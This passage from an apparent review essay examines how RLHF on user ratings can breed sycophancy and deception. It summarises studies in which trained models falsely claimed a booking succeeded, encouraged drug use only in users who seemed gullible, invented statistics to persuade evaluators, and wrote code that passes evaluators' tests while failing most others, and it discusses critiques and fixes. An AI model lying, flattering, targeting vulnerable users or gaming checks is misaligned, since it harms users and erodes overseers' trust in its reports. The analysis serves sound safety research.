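Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, treating the absence of a heart as a negative label. They then trained versions of Llama 3 70B with different weights on this reward, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. At the usual rate of about 1.0 heart per thousand messages, a 28% increase adds about 0.3 hearts per thousand, but the training changed the model's tone for all users.

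The model became noticeably more bubbly. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. When the team optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The falling scores are hard to reconcile with the claim in the study's introduction that the gain came while maintaining helpfulness and safety.

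### Learning which users reward harmful answers

A policy trained on user ratings may also have information about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what a model could learn from this information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds with KTO, which can use unpaired ratings, and simulated the users with language models.

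In one setting, the ticket-booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. The policy learned to claim it had made the booking. In another, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the policy learned to encourage them while giving the others sensible advice. It told one user, whose stored history suggested he was gullible, that his staff and family were to blame for his anger. It offered real help to another user who sent the same message but whose history suggested he was independent.

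The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would happen with real users. Williams and colleagues designed the users to reward harmful replies, and in the 2% test the stored histories contained clues to who they were. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them.

Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to prevent the harm. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data sometimes helped, but in the booking test the policy stopped lying and began talking users out of booking instead. Standard sycophancy benchmarks often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none in the 2% test. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could have the same weakness if they only measure average behaviour.

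### Three minutes to check an answer

For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired people to judge answers that two 7-billion-parameter models gave before and after RLHF. One model, a version of Llama 2, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to test each one.

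One version of the question-answering model was trained with rewards from a model of human judgements on similar questions, and the other with rewards from a general model of preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. Accuracy barely rose with any of these rewards, but evaluators approved more answers.

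| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing. Their effort didn't drop after RLHF, as they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs.

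After RLHF, the model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One answer, about the economics of open-access journals, included made-up statistics that an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The model's programs became harder to read but better at passing evaluators' tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before RLHF had passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

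As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models during training for truly correct answers, or for programs that passed all the tests. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

Only the people who judged the finished models had time limits. The judgements behind the task-specific reward came from people with no time limit, and the programming reward involved no human labels. The study therefore shows that hurried evaluators can miss a model's faults, but it doesn't measure how training on hurried labels compares with training on careful ones.

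### Problems in the question-answering experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found serious flaws. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the policy received only the first few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it. In the critics' rerun, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

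Chandna and colleagues then repeated training with the general reward model, but used the newer Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment. When they restored only the shortened passages, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The full passages therefore account for much of the gain, but the newer model or the added reasoning may have removed some of the original problem.

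The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. They found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, and that a tight output limit might have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, they say they'd be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

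In a reply on the same page, the original team argues that many developers still shorten texts in training, and that it withheld the passages on purpose because people with limited time can't check long documents. But the original article doesn't mention this choice and describes the set-up as standard practice. The team's result is good evidence that RLHF can make a model more misleading when nobody can check its answers, but weak evidence about RLHF with well-informed annotators. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

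### How a slight preference for agreement grows

The same process can produce both the flattery in the GPT-4o case and the invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' experiment. People's approval depends partly on correctness and partly on other qualities, such as warmth or confidence. If those qualities are easier to improve than correctness, training will improve them. This is a form of the over-optimisation described earlier.

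Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed mathematically how RLHF changes a model's answers to users who hold a false belief. Suppose a model agrees with the belief in 20% of its answers (odds of 1 to 4) and corrects it in the rest, and annotators prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, the best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β), where β is the weight on staying close to the starting model.

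| β | Agreement after training, starting from 20% | Agreement after training, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 36% |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same annotators would make the 55% estimate more precise but leave the table unchanged. Collecting several votes on each answer doesn't help either. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, Wen and colleagues' evaluators were right only 41.5% of the time. If they were equally likely to be wrong on every item, a majority of three would be right 37% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 4%.

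Agreement can also increase when annotators prefer corrections on average, so checking the average reward would not reveal this. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 10% are so charming that they score +1. With β at 1, agreement falls from 20% to 13%. With β at 0.25, it rises to 58% because the few charming answers dominate.

Real preference data seems to favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference datasets in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

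The proposed fix is to subtract a penalty just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level whenever the model agrees with the user. In the table's example, the penalty would be 0.2. The developer has to know when the user is wrong, or the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right. The penalty also doesn't reduce any sycophancy already in the starting model.

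*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers doesn't record whether the chosen one was better or just more agreeable. That is true of adding more labels with the same bias. But Shapira and colleagues' result depends on which answers the reward favours, so comparisons could reduce sycophancy if annotators checked the facts and reliably chose answers that corrected the user.

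### What user ratings are good for

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, which may not reflect what ordinary users want. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, their reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions from users. Meta hadn't trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score remains a good measure of satisfaction once training targets it. Han and colleagues also found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, but people who already liked the chatbot may have done both.

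Some of what users want is hard to put in a guideline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. These reactions are evidence of their preferences, even if OpenAI had good reasons to make the model less validating.

Developers can use user ratings without using them directly as rewards. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a company could use these ratings to find problem conversations, have trained annotators with time to check compare alternative answers, and reward the model based on their judgments. This would miss flattery that users enjoyed, so annotators would also need to review a random sample of the other conversations.

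### Paying for more time or better help

A typical 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read only about a fifth of it in their three minutes. Each judgement cost $1.50 to $3, five to ten times the 30 cents that Dubois and colleagues paid for a comparison of two short answers.

If evaluators spent 15 minutes on each judgement instead of three, the same wages would buy a fifth as many judgements. Before RLHF with the general reward, three-minute judgements were right about 59% of the time. Measured in bits, as in the earlier calculation about direction, five such judgements carry as much information as one that is right 70% of the time. If careful reading raised accuracy to 90%, the slower judgements would carry about 4.5 times as much information per hour. The 90% is an assumption, because Wen and colleagues didn't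 vary the time limit. The calculation also treats errors as independent, which overstates the information in the quick judgements if evaluators all fall for the same arguments.

Fatigue could matter as well as time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that sustained strain may change what annotators reward, even when no answer agrees with a user's belief. If so, labels from a full day of difficult work could have a bias that doesn't show up in a short trial.

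AI tools might help people check more in the same time. Wen and colleagues list tools such as breaking a task into parts, generating test cases, writing critiques and having two models debate. They note that researchers had tested most of these without the subtle, misleading errors that fooled the evaluators in their own study. A fair test would use answers from a model trained to win people's approval and measure how many wrong answers people accept with each kind of help.
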